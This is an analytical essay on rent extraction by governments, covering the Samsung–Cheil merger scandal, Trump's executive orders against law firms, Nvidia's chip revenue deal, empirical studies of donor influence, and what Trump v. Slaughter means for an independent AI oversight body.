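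The merger needed two-thirds of the votes at C&T, and Elliott, an American hedge fund with 7.12 per cent of the shares, was campaigning against it. The National Pension Service, which manages South Korea's public pension fund, was the largest single shareholder, with more than 11 per cent, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Mason Capital and Elliott Associates Awards* (2024). The fund's rules required it to oppose mergers likely to damage shareholder value and to send difficult cases to a committee of outside experts, which had just rejected a similar merger at another conglomerate.

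On 29 June 2015 Park told her senior secretaries "to take good care of the NPS voting rights". Her staff passed the order to the health ministry, which supervises the fund, and the minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, told his officials that the merger had to go through. The next day the officials told the fund's chief investment officer, Hong Wan-seon, and his colleagues that the fund's own investment committee should decide rather than the experts. One official remarked that "even a little child will know the answer", but warned them not to mention the minister.

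On 30 June the fund's researchers had estimated that a fair exchange was 0.64 of a Cheil share for each C&T share. The merger terms offered 0.35. By the time of the vote the researchers had cut their estimate to 0.46 and calculated that the merger would create 2 trillion won in extra value, just enough to cover the remaining gap. An internal audit later found that they had kept raising the assumed sales growth by 5 per cent until they reached that figure. The work took four hours. Some of the fund's staff protested about bypassing the experts, without effect. On 10 July eight of the committee's 12 members voted for the merger, one more than it needed. A week later 69.53 per cent of the votes at C&T were in favour, and the merger would have failed without the fund's votes.

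The orders are unusually well documented, but Park's motive is less clear. She told investigators that she had worried about a foreign hedge fund attacking a leading Korean company, and analysts disagreed about the merger's merits. Judges also disagree about whether the pressure changed the result. South Korean courts dismissed shareholders' claims for damages in 2022 because they found it difficult to say that Hong had affected the committee's vote. An arbitration tribunal that heard a claim by Mason, another American investor, found that the experts would have rejected the merger if officials had let them decide. Financial News (2025) reported that South Korea paid Mason about 74.6 billion won after tax. Elliott won a similar award, but Foxton set it aside in February 2026 because he did not accept that the pension fund was part of the government. Elliott's case may have to start again,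 according to Financial News' *Government wins 160 billion won ISDS case against Elliott* (2026).

In August 2017 a Seoul court convicted Lee of bribery and sentenced him to five years in prison. It counted the equestrian and winter sports money as bribes, but not the money for the foundations, which Samsung had given alongside dozens of other companies at the business federation's request. An appeal court freed him in February 2018 with a suspended sentence. It said Park had bullied Samsung's managers, and it counted much less of the money as bribes. The Supreme Court reversed much of that in August 2019, ruling that the horses were bribes too and that Samsung had wanted help with the succession in return. In January 2021 the Seoul High Court sentenced Lee to two and a half years. It accepted that a president's request is very hard to refuse and gave him a shorter sentence for that reason,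 but it did not accept this as a defence.

In Choi's case, the Supreme Court also interpreted coercion narrowly, holding that requests from the president's office for donations were not legally threats unless officials had warned of some harm. The court that resentenced Park in July 2020 therefore cleared her of coercion, but it convicted her of bribery and abuse of power and gave her 20 years in prison. The courts found that Lee had sought Park's help with the succession as a whole but, because of the timing, not with the merger in particular. Foxton found the two hard to separate because the merger was a main part of the succession plan. Moon and Hong each received two and a half years for their parts in the fund's vote.

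Lee was paroled in August 2021, and President Moon Jae-in pardoned Park that December. In August 2022 President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had helped investigate the scandal as a prosecutor, pardoned Lee on the ground that the economy needed him. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Lee with breaking securities law to push the merger through. A Seoul court acquitted him in February 2024, and the Supreme Court made the acquittal final in July 2025. The acquittal is consistent with the bribery conviction, because the second case concerned how Samsung carried out the merger, not what it paid Park's friend. The appeal court in the second case found that the merger had business purposes as well as helping Lee keep control.

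The Samsung case fits both descriptions. Park asked for the money, and Lee had reason to fear refusing, but he also ended up with firmer control of the group than before.

### Law firms that paid and law firms that sued

Trump's executive orders against five law firms, signed in March and April 2025, come closer to pure extraction. The firms had employed his opponents or taken on cases he disliked. The orders required agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and review their clients' government contracts. The threat to contracts was the most dangerous to the firms, because clients could escape it by changing lawyers.

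One of the five, Paul Weiss, settled within a week. It promised free legal work worth $40 million for causes it and Trump both supported, and Trump withdrew what MIT Sloan Management Review calls "a crushing executive order". Eight other firms made agreements before receiving an order. Skadden, the first of them, pledged $100 million, and the nine firms together promised $940 million. The White House said the agreements corrected misconduct, including hiring practices it considered discriminatory, and several firms said the work matched what they already did.

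Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the orders against them. In May and June 2025, four federal judges each struck down one of the orders, chiefly because the orders punished firms for speech and clients that the First Amendment protects. The government appealed.

The rulings support Sidak's view that suing can protect a company better than paying, at least against an order this weak, but they don't show that the nine firms miscalculated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order would cost a firm $500 million if it survived, that it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and that suing costs $10 million. Paying is then worth up to $60 million. If clients worth another $60 million would leave before the judge ruled, the limit rises to $120 million, and a pledge of $100 million in free work looks sensible. Many of the firms that settled also earned much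 of their income from mergers, for which they constantly need the cooperation of antitrust and other officials, and a court ruling against the order would not guarantee that cooperation.

There is little public evidence that the firms gained anything beyond safety, and some evidence of losses. Several prominent partners left Paul Weiss, and Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner & Block, which had sued. The agreements also did not specify exactly what the firms owed. Trump soon suggested using the firms for trade negotiations and for helping the coal industry.

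### Fifteen per cent of chip sales

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American export limits. In April 2025 the administration began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales and led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. In July the company said the government would grant licences. In August Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip, and AMD would do the same for its MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down.

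Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nvidia made a profit of $50 on every $100 of H20 sales before April. It earned nothing while the restriction lasted and would earn $35 under the agreement. The licence was a valuable favour compared with Nvidia's position in July, but it left the company $15 worse off than in March, a loss it accepted because the alternative was to earn nothing.

The fair comparison depends on why the administration restricted the chip. If officials believed that the H20 would help China's armed forces, Nvidia had no claim to resume selling it, but taking a share of the revenue would not make the chip less dangerous. If they did not believe it, the restriction worked like McChesney's beer tax. Trump said the chip was obsolete, and his officials argued that selling it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Those are reasons to grant the licences,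 but they do not explain the demand for 15 per cent of the revenue.

The arrangement differs from every informal channel described so far because the money was meant for the Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hobbs Act extortion does not cover conduct entirely for a government body's benefit. But the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars the government from charging fees for export licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results in late August, the administration had still not published a rule for collecting the share, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. For the later H200 chip, the administration imposed its 25 per cent in January 2026 as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. Neither company sued. Unlike the law firms, each could have been worse off after winning, because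 a court that struck down the share might have left it without the licences.

### The Medici vicious circle

Nvidia was worth asking for payment because it was very profitable. Sidak expected politicians to extract rents from successful innovators, since a new company has little for them to take. Zingales argues that a company with market power can offer politicians more, because it can credibly promise jobs and support for years ahead, and has more to fear from them, because a hostile government could seize its large profits. It therefore has both the means and the need to win political power, which it can use to keep out competitors and increase its market power. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that grew rich and came to rule Florence.

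His longest-running example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on Britain's Asian trade in 1600. It lent the Treasury £3.2 million, paid bribes and kept at least part of its monopoly until 1833. The loan suited both a government that needed money and a company that wanted protection, so either side can start the cycle of favours and payments. A company that has paid to be left alone also knows whom to approach for further favours.

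The evidence that the circle operates in modern America is weaker. Zingales points out that more than three-quarters of US industries became more concentrated over two decades, but he also gives other causes, such as products that become more useful as more people use them. Market power does not always buy protection. Federal judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology.

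Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, expects the most advanced AI companies to be especially exposed to the circle, because a handful of them may hold much of the industry's value, prestige and government contracts. Wilf-Townsend adds that an administration that treated Anthropic harshly in 2026 could later do favours for it or one of its rivals.

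### When the regulator is the threat

Under rent extraction, officials use an oversight agency's powers to threaten the companies it oversees, so the usual remedy for a lenient agency, more staff and stronger powers, can give them more to threaten with. An investigation, a refused licence or a bad test result becomes something to bargain with. Testers could find a real fault in an AI model and report it honestly, and a minister's aide could then let the company know that publication might depend on what it offers. The company would have good reason to resist the agency, and the public would have trouble telling a sound finding from extortion. The maker of a dangerous model could call any unwelcome result political, and many people would believe it.

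McChesney concluded that a smaller government has less to sell. But Trump used security clearances and building passes to threaten law firms, and export licences to ask for a share of Nvidia's revenue. These powers exist for other purposes, and he needed no regulator of law firms or AI to use them. An AI company in a country with no AI rules would still need export licences, government contracts and merger approvals. Closing the agency that tests AI models would remove one of the president's weaker threats and leave the stronger ones.

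## Whether favours change official decisions

By late April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, federal agencies had dropped or paused cases against 17 companies that had given to his inauguration. The gifts made a difference only if the agencies would have treated the companies worse without them:

effect of a favour = what the official decided − what the official would have decided without it

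Nobody can observe whether a favour changed a decision, because a president rules on a merger or a pardon once and cannot rule on it again without the gift. Researchers therefore compare people who gave with similar people who did not, but this comparison is misleading if the givers differ in some other way that affects the decision.

Donors usually differ from non-donors, which makes it hard to tell whether a gift changed a decision. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes the most common problem. As with Bernie Ecclestone's gift to Labour, donors often choose politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. Company size also matters, because a company that can spare $1 million usually has several government cases open at once, good lawyers to fight them and thousands of employees whose jobs worry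 politicians. A president may also favour a whole industry for his own reasons, which helps companies in that industry whether or not they gave.

The comparison can also hide a real effect. Kalla and Broockman point out that donors may give most to politicians whose support is in doubt. If the companies in the worst trouble gave the most in 2025, their gifts could have helped them and still left them no better off than the average company.

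Shared views probably explain little of the giving to Trump's inauguration. Many donors had sharply criticised him, according to NOTUS's *These Corporations Fought Trump in His First Term and Gave Big*, and Boeing and Lockheed Martin gave $1 million each to both his inauguration and Joe Biden's. Donors' size and industry are harder to rule out as explanations.

### What a connection is worth to shareholders

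*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) estimates what ties to Indonesia's president, Suharto, were worth to companies, using rumours about his health that repeatedly unsettled the Jakarta stock exchange between 1995 and 1997. Suharto had ruled for about three decades, and his children and friends owned some of the country's largest companies. A Jakarta consultancy had scored the 25 largest business groups from one to five for how much their profits depended on political connections, which gave Fisman scores for 79 listed companies. He compared their share prices during six episodes of bad news about Suharto's health.

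Companies with higher scores lost more in all six. One extra point on the scale cost a company between 0.24 and 0.95 percentage points, and the gap was wider when the market as a whole fell further. Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20 per cent. His equation then gives:

extra loss per point on the scale = 0.19 + (0.28 × 20) ≈ 5.8 percentage points

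The scale has four steps from bottom to top, so the best-connected companies would have lost about 23 points more than the least connected. Fisman warns that this estimate extrapolates far beyond the rumours he observed. He ruled out that connected companies are simply more sensitive to bad news, because their shares fell no further than others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997.

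Fisman found no systematic link between the scores and share prices in the months around Suharto's actual resignation in May 1998, when riots and a collapsing currency were also moving the market and investors had long expected him to go. But *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank working paper, reports that companies connected to Suharto lost substantial market share after he left, so investors had probably been right that the connections were valuable.

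Fisman's study of companies connected to President Suharto of Indonesia is the closest of the main studies to executive capture, because it concerns the head of a government. However, it measures whole relationships, including companies that Suharto's own children owned, and doesn't identify any gift or decision. Suharto also faced far fewer checks than an American president. Fisman cites an earlier American study by Brian Roberts, which found that companies tied to Senator Henry Jackson lost value when he died unexpectedly, while those tied to his successor on the Armed Services Committee gained. The effects were small. Fisman and four colleagues later applied the same approach to Dick Cheney, vice-president under George W. Bush, and estimated that personal ties to him were worth nothing to shareholders.

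Investors may expect Trump to treat some companies favourably. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, studied companies in the Russell 3000, which covers most of the US stock market by value. Five days after the 2024 election, companies whose chief executives leaned Republican in their political donations had gained 3.5 percentage points more than those whose chief executives leaned Democratic. Investors evidently expected the first group to do better under Trump, but perhaps only because Republican executives are more common in industries his policies would help, such as oil. Ahmed, Hossain and Saadi (2026), in *Political Corruption, Regulatory Red Tapes and Stock Returns*, found stronger share-price reactions around the 2025 inauguration among companies based in more corrupt states, which they attribute to hopes of favourable treatment. Neither study sorts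 companies by whether they gave to the inauguration.

### Whether money opens the door

Kalla and Broockman avoided the problem of the missing decision by running an experiment. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives to ask for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The members all belonged to the same party and had not yet co-sponsored the bill. Those who wanted to attend were always local supporters who had given to political campaigns. CREDO called them "local campaign donors" in a third of the emails, chosen at random, and "local constituents" in the rest.

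When the email mentioned donors, 12.5 per cent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, against 2.4 per cent when it did not. With the next rank of senior aides included, the figures are 18.8 and 5.5 per cent. The counts are small (8 of 64 offices against 3 of 127 in the first comparison), but Kalla and Broockman calculate that gaps this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. Because the wording was assigned at random, shared views and the size of the donor cannot explain the difference.

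The experiment measured whether offices granted meetings, not whether members changed their official decisions. Nine members co-sponsored the bill while the experiment was running, in equal proportions in the two groups. The experiment also left open why the word "donors" worked. An office may have hoped for money, or may have assumed that donors cared more about the bill and knew more about it. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?* reports another field experiment, in which Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors did better. The results are compatible, because the law requires a city to answer a records request but gives nobody a right to meet a chief of staff.

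Presidents have even less time, so the finding probably applies to them too. Donating matters less for a company like Nvidia, whose chief executive could see any president without it, than for a smaller company. Trulieve, a marijuana retailer, gave $750,000 to Trump's inauguration. Its chief executive, Kim Rivers, urged Trump at several meetings, including a donor dinner, to loosen federal restrictions on cannabis, and he did so in December 2025. Rivers declined to say whether she would have had those meetings without donating, according to *Hundreds of Big Post-Election Donors Have Benefited From Trump's Return to Office*, a *New York Times* investigation (Yourish, Vogel and Smart, 2025).

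### Gifts to causes and lunches for doctors

A company that wants to please a politician can give to a charity the politician likes. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for this in the grants of 324 charitable foundations attached to large American companies between 1998 and 2014. When a member of Congress joins a committee that handles the issues a company lobbies on, the member becomes more useful to the company, but the charities in the member's district are no more deserving than before. Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company's giving to the same district over time and found that it rose when the district's member joined such a committee.

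Campaign contributions from the companies' political action committees rose too, and much more steeply. If the number of relevant issues a member's committees covered went up by 1 per cent, these contributions rose by 0.637 per cent and charitable grants by 0.040 per cent. Bertrand and colleagues assume that the contributions are wholly political, so the ratio estimates how much of the charity is:

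politically motivated share of corporate charity = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3 per cent

This share, 6.3 per cent, of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, roughly two and a half times what their political action committees gave to candidates. The estimate assumes that a politician's committee seat makes contributions and charity more useful to a company to the same degree. If the seat increases the usefulness of contributions twice as much, the share doubles to 12.6 per cent. Bertrand and colleagues also found that a charity was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant if a politician sat on its board, after allowing for the charity's size, state and type of work.

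Of the main studies, the one by Bertrand and colleagues is the most relevant to presidential libraries and ballrooms, because it shows that companies use gifts to an official's favoured causes as a political tool. They say their method cannot measure what the companies got in return, so the study does not show that the gifts change official decisions. The method would also be hard to apply to a president, who matters to every large company all the time and never changes committee.

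Doctors' prescriptions are easier to study than presidential decisions because there are millions of them. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, matched records of drug companies' payments with the prescriptions of 279,669 American doctors. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of four brand-name drugs chose that drug over its rivals more often than doctors who had received no such meal. The odds ratios ran from 1.18 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin to 2.18 for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. For rosuvastatin, this corresponds to a modest rise from 8.8 per cent of a doctor's statin prescriptions, the average share, to about 10.2 per cent.

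DeJong and colleagues call this an association and not a cause. Sales representatives may buy lunch for doctors who already like the drug. The payment records also began in August 2013, while the prescriptions covered the whole year, so some of the prescribing came before the meal. A later study of 102,590 doctors, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, partly addressed this problem by pairing paid doctors with similar unpaid ones and looking at the following year. Doctors who had taken payments in 2016 made about 58 more insulin claims in 2017 than the unpaid doctors, but the difference in year-to-year change was only 2.4 claims. Most of the gap therefore already existed in 2016, either because the payments had already affected prescribing or because the companies had picked heavy prescribers.

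The evidence on drug company lunches for doctors applies more directly to agency staff than to presidents, who hear from far more competing advisers than a doctor choosing between two statins. Most federal employees could legally accept a meal worth less than $20, and the association between meals and prescribing appears at about that price. But the lunches also come with a sales talk, so nobody can tell whether the food or the information influenced the doctors.

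### The 17 inaugural donors

Public Citizen's *Trump's Inauguration Donor Pool Includes $50 Million in Contributions from Corporations* compared the list of inaugural donors with the group's own database of federal investigations and lawsuits. It found 58 donors that faced at least 88 enforcement actions when Trump took office. Of these donors, 17 had since seen a case dropped or paused, 11 through dismissal or withdrawal and six through a halt. Rick Claypool, the group's researcher, said such companies "are trying to buy good will".

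Seventeen of 58 is 29 per cent, but the administration was dropping cases against companies of every kind. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by early March it had halted or tried to dismiss cases against at least 89 companies, a quarter of the prominent ones Public Citizen followed. Common Dreams' *How Trump Promotes Grotesque Corporate Lawlessness* (2025) gave a fuller count after Trump's first 100 days, when agencies had halted or dropped 126 of more than 500 actions, about 25 per cent. Of 71 donors facing 102 actions, 21 had received relief, or 30 per cent.

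The gap between 30 and 25 per cent is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts actions. Suppose agencies dropped a quarter of all actions at random. A company facing one action would have a 25 per cent chance of relief, and a company facing two would have a 44 per cent chance of relief on at least one. Most of the donors faced one action, but several faced three or more, and Amazon faced seven. About a third of donors would therefore have got some relief by chance, slightly more than actually did.

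Public Citizen's table also shows which policy most of the 17 benefited from.

| General policy | Inaugural donors that benefited |
|---|---|
| Retreat from cryptocurrency cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Coinbase, Consensys, Ripple, Robinhood, Yuga Labs |
| Freeze at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Bank of America, Capital One, JPMorgan, Meta, Walmart |
| Halt to enforcement of the law against foreign bribery | Cognizant, Ericsson, Pfizer, Toyota |
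| Freeze on civil rights cases at the Justice Department | CoreCivic |
| None listed | GEO Group, Google |

Google is a weak example of a company receiving favourable treatment. The Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI businesses, but it still wanted a judge to break up the company.

A favour can be a policy that benefits a whole industry. Yourish and colleagues found that cryptocurrency companies and executives gave at least $58 million to Trump's causes after the election. The SEC's change of course on cryptocurrency also helped companies that gave nothing. But Trump had already promised that change during his campaign, and the agency was cutting back enforcement generally. New SEC enforcement actions fell by 27 per cent to 313 in the 2025 fiscal year, the lowest in a decade, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*.

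Comparing cases within one industry avoids part of this difficulty, and the best available comparison looks worse for the administration. *The New York Times* examined the SEC's cryptocurrency cases. According to a summary by AllMind AI, a financial research service, the SEC had dismissed seven cases and paused, settled or given ground in seven more. Eight of those 14 cases involved people or companies with known ties to the administration, while none of the nine continuing cases did. If ties made no difference, the chance of all eight connected cases falling among the 14 would be about 0.6%.

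Besides favours and chance, the SEC's enforcement priorities could explain the link between ties and leniency. Its new leaders said they would keep pursuing cases in which small investors had lost money, and they closed cases that rested on legal theories they rejected, such as the claim that exchanges should have registered. A large exchange is more likely than a small-time fraudster to face charges based on those theories, and also more likely to have money to give. Reporters may also have searched harder for ties where the SEC had been lenient.

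### 197 of 346 large donors

Yourish and colleagues traced more than half a billion dollars to 346 donors who had each given at least $250,000 to Trump's causes since the election. The causes included the inauguration, the ballroom and MAGA Inc. At least 197 of the donors, or 57 per cent, had benefited from the administration's actions or belonged to an industry that had. Without a comparison group this figure means little:

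excess among donors = share of donors who benefited − share of similar non-donors who benefited

If half of similar non-donors also benefited, the donors' rate was 7 points higher, a difference of about 24 of the 346 donors. If only a fifth did, the gap is 37 points. The share of non-donors who benefited could well be above half, because the test counts anyone whose industry gained, and Trump's tax cuts and deregulation helped most large American companies in some way. Even a 7-point gap could be luck, since chance alone would produce one at least that wide about one time in 15 with a comparison group of the same size.

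Other tallies have the same gap. Moore helped compile a list of the benefits that more than 150 top donors had received, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published a similar report in November 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The Impact of Big Money and Secret Spending on Trump's Second Inauguration* notes that Pilgrim's, the poultry company that gave $5 million, benefited two months later from a waiver that let it keep running its production lines at higher speeds. But the Agriculture Department had announced that policy for pork and poultry plants generally.

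Yourish and colleagues write that it is "not possible to prove" that any donation led directly to favourable treatment. Their reporting does suggest that Trump knew about the donations, which could hardly have influenced him otherwise. Four people familiar with the fundraising said that he closely tracks which companies have given and how much, and five said that well-connected lobbyists advise clients to give in order to win him over.

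The White House denies that donors get special treatment. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston said Trump's "only motivation" was to improve Americans' lives and make the country greater, and that his donors "should be celebrated, not attacked". An SEC spokesman said politics had "nothing to do with" its decisions on cryptocurrency cases, which followed views its leaders had long expressed in public.

### Donors refused and non-donors favoured

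Several donors to the inauguration still faced federal enforcement. Hewlett Packard Enterprise gave $250,000, and the Justice Department sued to block its purchase of Juniper ten days after the ceremony. Uber gave $2 million, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it in April 2025 over its billing. Amazon, another donor, agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case over its Prime subscriptions. The SEC did try to cut the $125 million penalty of Ripple, which gave $4.9 million, but a judge refused.

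Some donors received an unfavourable decision and then a favourable one. Oak View Group, a venue manager, gave $250,000 while antitrust lawyers were examining it. The Justice Department later charged its co-founder, Timothy Leiweke, who pleaded not guilty, and Trump pardoned him before the trial. Leiweke's lawyer denied any link to the donation. The meatpackers received the favourable decision first, when the department closed old investigations that covered Tyson and the parent company of Pilgrim's. It then called for new ones.

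Many companies got relief without donating. Claypool (2026), in *Canceled Corporate Enforcement*, counted 166 companies whose cases the administration had cancelled or frozen in its first year. Of these, 31 had given to the inauguration or the ballroom, and 111 had no listed tie to Trump or his administration. GE Healthcare and Peloton, for example, each had two actions cancelled and had no listed ties. The CFPB dropped its lawsuit over fraud on the Zelle payment network against Bank of America and JPMorgan, which had given to the inauguration, and also against Wells Fargo, which is not among the donors Public Citizen found.

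These examples rule out the simplest accusation, that Trump's administration sold relief to those who paid and withheld it from everyone else. A gift could still slightly improve a company's chances. Amazon might have paid more than $2.5 billion if it had given nothing. Claypool acknowledges that some of the cancelled cases would have ended under any president, because many investigations never lead to charges.

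### Evidence that would settle the question

A better test would start with every company that had a federal case open on 20 January 2025, rather than with the donors. Researchers could record the agency, the allegation, the size of the company and how far the case had got. People who did not know which companies had donated would judge how favourably each case ended. Researchers could then compare donors with non-donors that faced the same agency over the same kind of allegation. Public Citizen's database would be a good start, although it misses investigations that neither side has disclosed.

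Such a test could detect only large effects. With 71 donors, about 400 other cases and a quarter of all cases dropped, it would often miss a gap of less than about 16 percentage points. Failing to find a difference would therefore not show that the administration hadn't favoured donors, since a company might pay $1 million to improve its chances by five points.

Agencies' internal files would be more informative, because career staff often record their recommendations before their political superiors decide. Those recommendations are the closest guide to what the agency would have decided without the favour. Julio Herrera Velutini, a banker charged with bribing Puerto Rico's governor, got a misdemeanour plea deal after senior Justice Department officials overruled prosecutors who wanted a harsher sentence. His daughter had given $2.5 million to MAGA Inc. The department says the donation had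 no influence, and a single case cannot show otherwise. If political appointees overruled their staff in donors' favour in, say, 30 per cent of cases, and in favour of similar non-donors in 10 per cent, the denial would be much harder to believe.

Donor lists show who gave, but not who refused or was never asked. The fundraisers' records of whom they asked would therefore help to distinguish attempts to buy favour from payments for protection. The fundraisers presumably keep some such record, since the one who called Nvidia could describe what other donors had done, and congressional committees could subpoena it.

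## What independence means for an AI oversight body

Staff recommendations can show whether a favour changed a decision only if staff are free to reach their own conclusions and write them down, and if people outside the agency can read them. These conditions depend on the agency's independence, the degree to which interested parties cannot control or influence its appointments, budget, access, findings and publications. For a body that tests AI models, the interested parties are the companies that make the models and the president or ministers those companies may want to please.

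### The parts of independence

Suppose a government laboratory correctly finds that a new AI model can help an amateur break into a bank's computers. The finding could still have no effect. Whoever appoints the laboratory's head could replace that person with someone more obliging, and whoever sets the budget could close the team that tests for cyberattacks. If the laboratory needs the consent of the model's developer to see its models, the developer could hold back the next one. A superior could soften the report or never release it. And if no statute defines the laboratory's duties, a minister could lawfully tell it to study something else.

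A strong point in one place does little to make up for a weak one elsewhere, because a finding has to get through every stage:

chance that a fault becomes public = chance of getting the model × chance of finding the fault × chance of publishing the result

With invented values of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, the overall chance is 9 per cent. A much larger budget might raise the chance of finding the fault from 50 to 70 per cent, which would bring the overall chance to about 13 per cent. A legal right to publish that raised the last value from 20 to 90 per cent would bring the overall chance to about 40 per cent on the original budget.

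Protecting an oversight body from one interested party can expose it to the other. A laboratory funded by fees from AI companies would have little to fear from a president's budget cuts, but it would have reason to keep those companies happy.

### The case for presidential control

A body that answered to nobody could be lazy, mistaken or captured, and voters could do nothing about it. The Supreme Court made this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which greatly increased presidents' power over agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". If five commissioners on long fixed terms approved a dangerous AI model, voters could not remove any of them.

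Roberts added that officials a president cannot dismiss are still subject to politics, because they come to depend more on Congress, which controls their budgets. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in the case.

Protection from dismissal can also shelter a captured official. William Humphrey, a former congressman, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in his concurring opinion that Humphrey had close connections with lumber companies in the north-west, which had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him in 1933, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Roosevelt had no right to. Congress built its independent agencies on that precedent, although Humphrey's own independence from industry was doubtful.

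The other argument for presidential control is speed. A president can act on secret intelligence within hours, while a commission has to meet, deliberate and vote. This matters when a new model can find flaws in the software that runs banks or power stations. But speed helps only if somebody has already done the testing. According to the think tank IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force in 2026 after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to a meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

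Accountability to voters and the need to respond to emergencies justify a president's control over decisions better than control over findings. Voters cannot blame a president for ignoring a test result they have never heard of, and most tests do not involve emergencies. A laboratory may have to keep the details of a software flaw secret until someone fixes it, but it can often disclose that it tested a model and how the model performed.

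### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law in almost every industry. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. A president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the failings listed in the law. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which had to follow the 1935 ruling, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's*.

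Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. One person cannot enforce every federal law, so Congress provides officers to help. Because those officers use the president's power, he reasoned, the president must be able to dismiss them. For history he relied on the first Congress, which set up the earliest departments in 1789 under laws that assumed a president could remove their heads. He also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), a dispute over a postmaster. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the name of the United States, and that all of this is executive power.

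Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, that the Constitution does not mention removal. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's* to build the modern government, she wrote. Presidents also already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly. Without removal protection, she argued, a president could turn agencies against enemies and use them "to grant favors to allies".

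Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this worry. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, but might not survive if it also faced a hostile FTC rule and prosecution for a crime that the Securities and Exchange Commission had defined. Sotomayor would let Congress limit the president's control over some agencies, while Gorsuch would have the courts take lawmaking and judging away from the agencies, so that a president who controls them has fewer powers to use.

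The ruling has exceptions. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that decision narrow because the administration had not let the governor argue her case before Trump dismissed her. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court.

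The majority did not say whether its reasoning applies to lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of its language was "exceptionally broad", and the newspaper reported that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. That would matter to government scientists who test AI models, because civil service rules are their main protection against being fired for an unwelcome result. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 regulation already allows the government to exempt tens of thousands more positions from those rules, on the ground that the people in those jobs influence policy.

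### What the ruling means for the FTC and an AI commission

The FTC keeps all its powers, and commissioners without protection from dismissal can still act against the president's donors. Since Trump dismissed the two Democrats, the agency has taken Meta to trial and obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon. But a commissioner who votes to sue a company the president favours now risks dismissal for that vote. The rule that no more than three commissioners can belong to one party also has little effect if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty.

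Before the ruling, a commission on the same model was a popular proposal for overseeing AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an "independent oversight body" that would license AI companies, and Wilf-Townsend recalls that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. Under *Slaughter*, granting or refusing a licence is an exercise of executive power because it applies the law to a private company, so a president could dismiss the commission's members at will.

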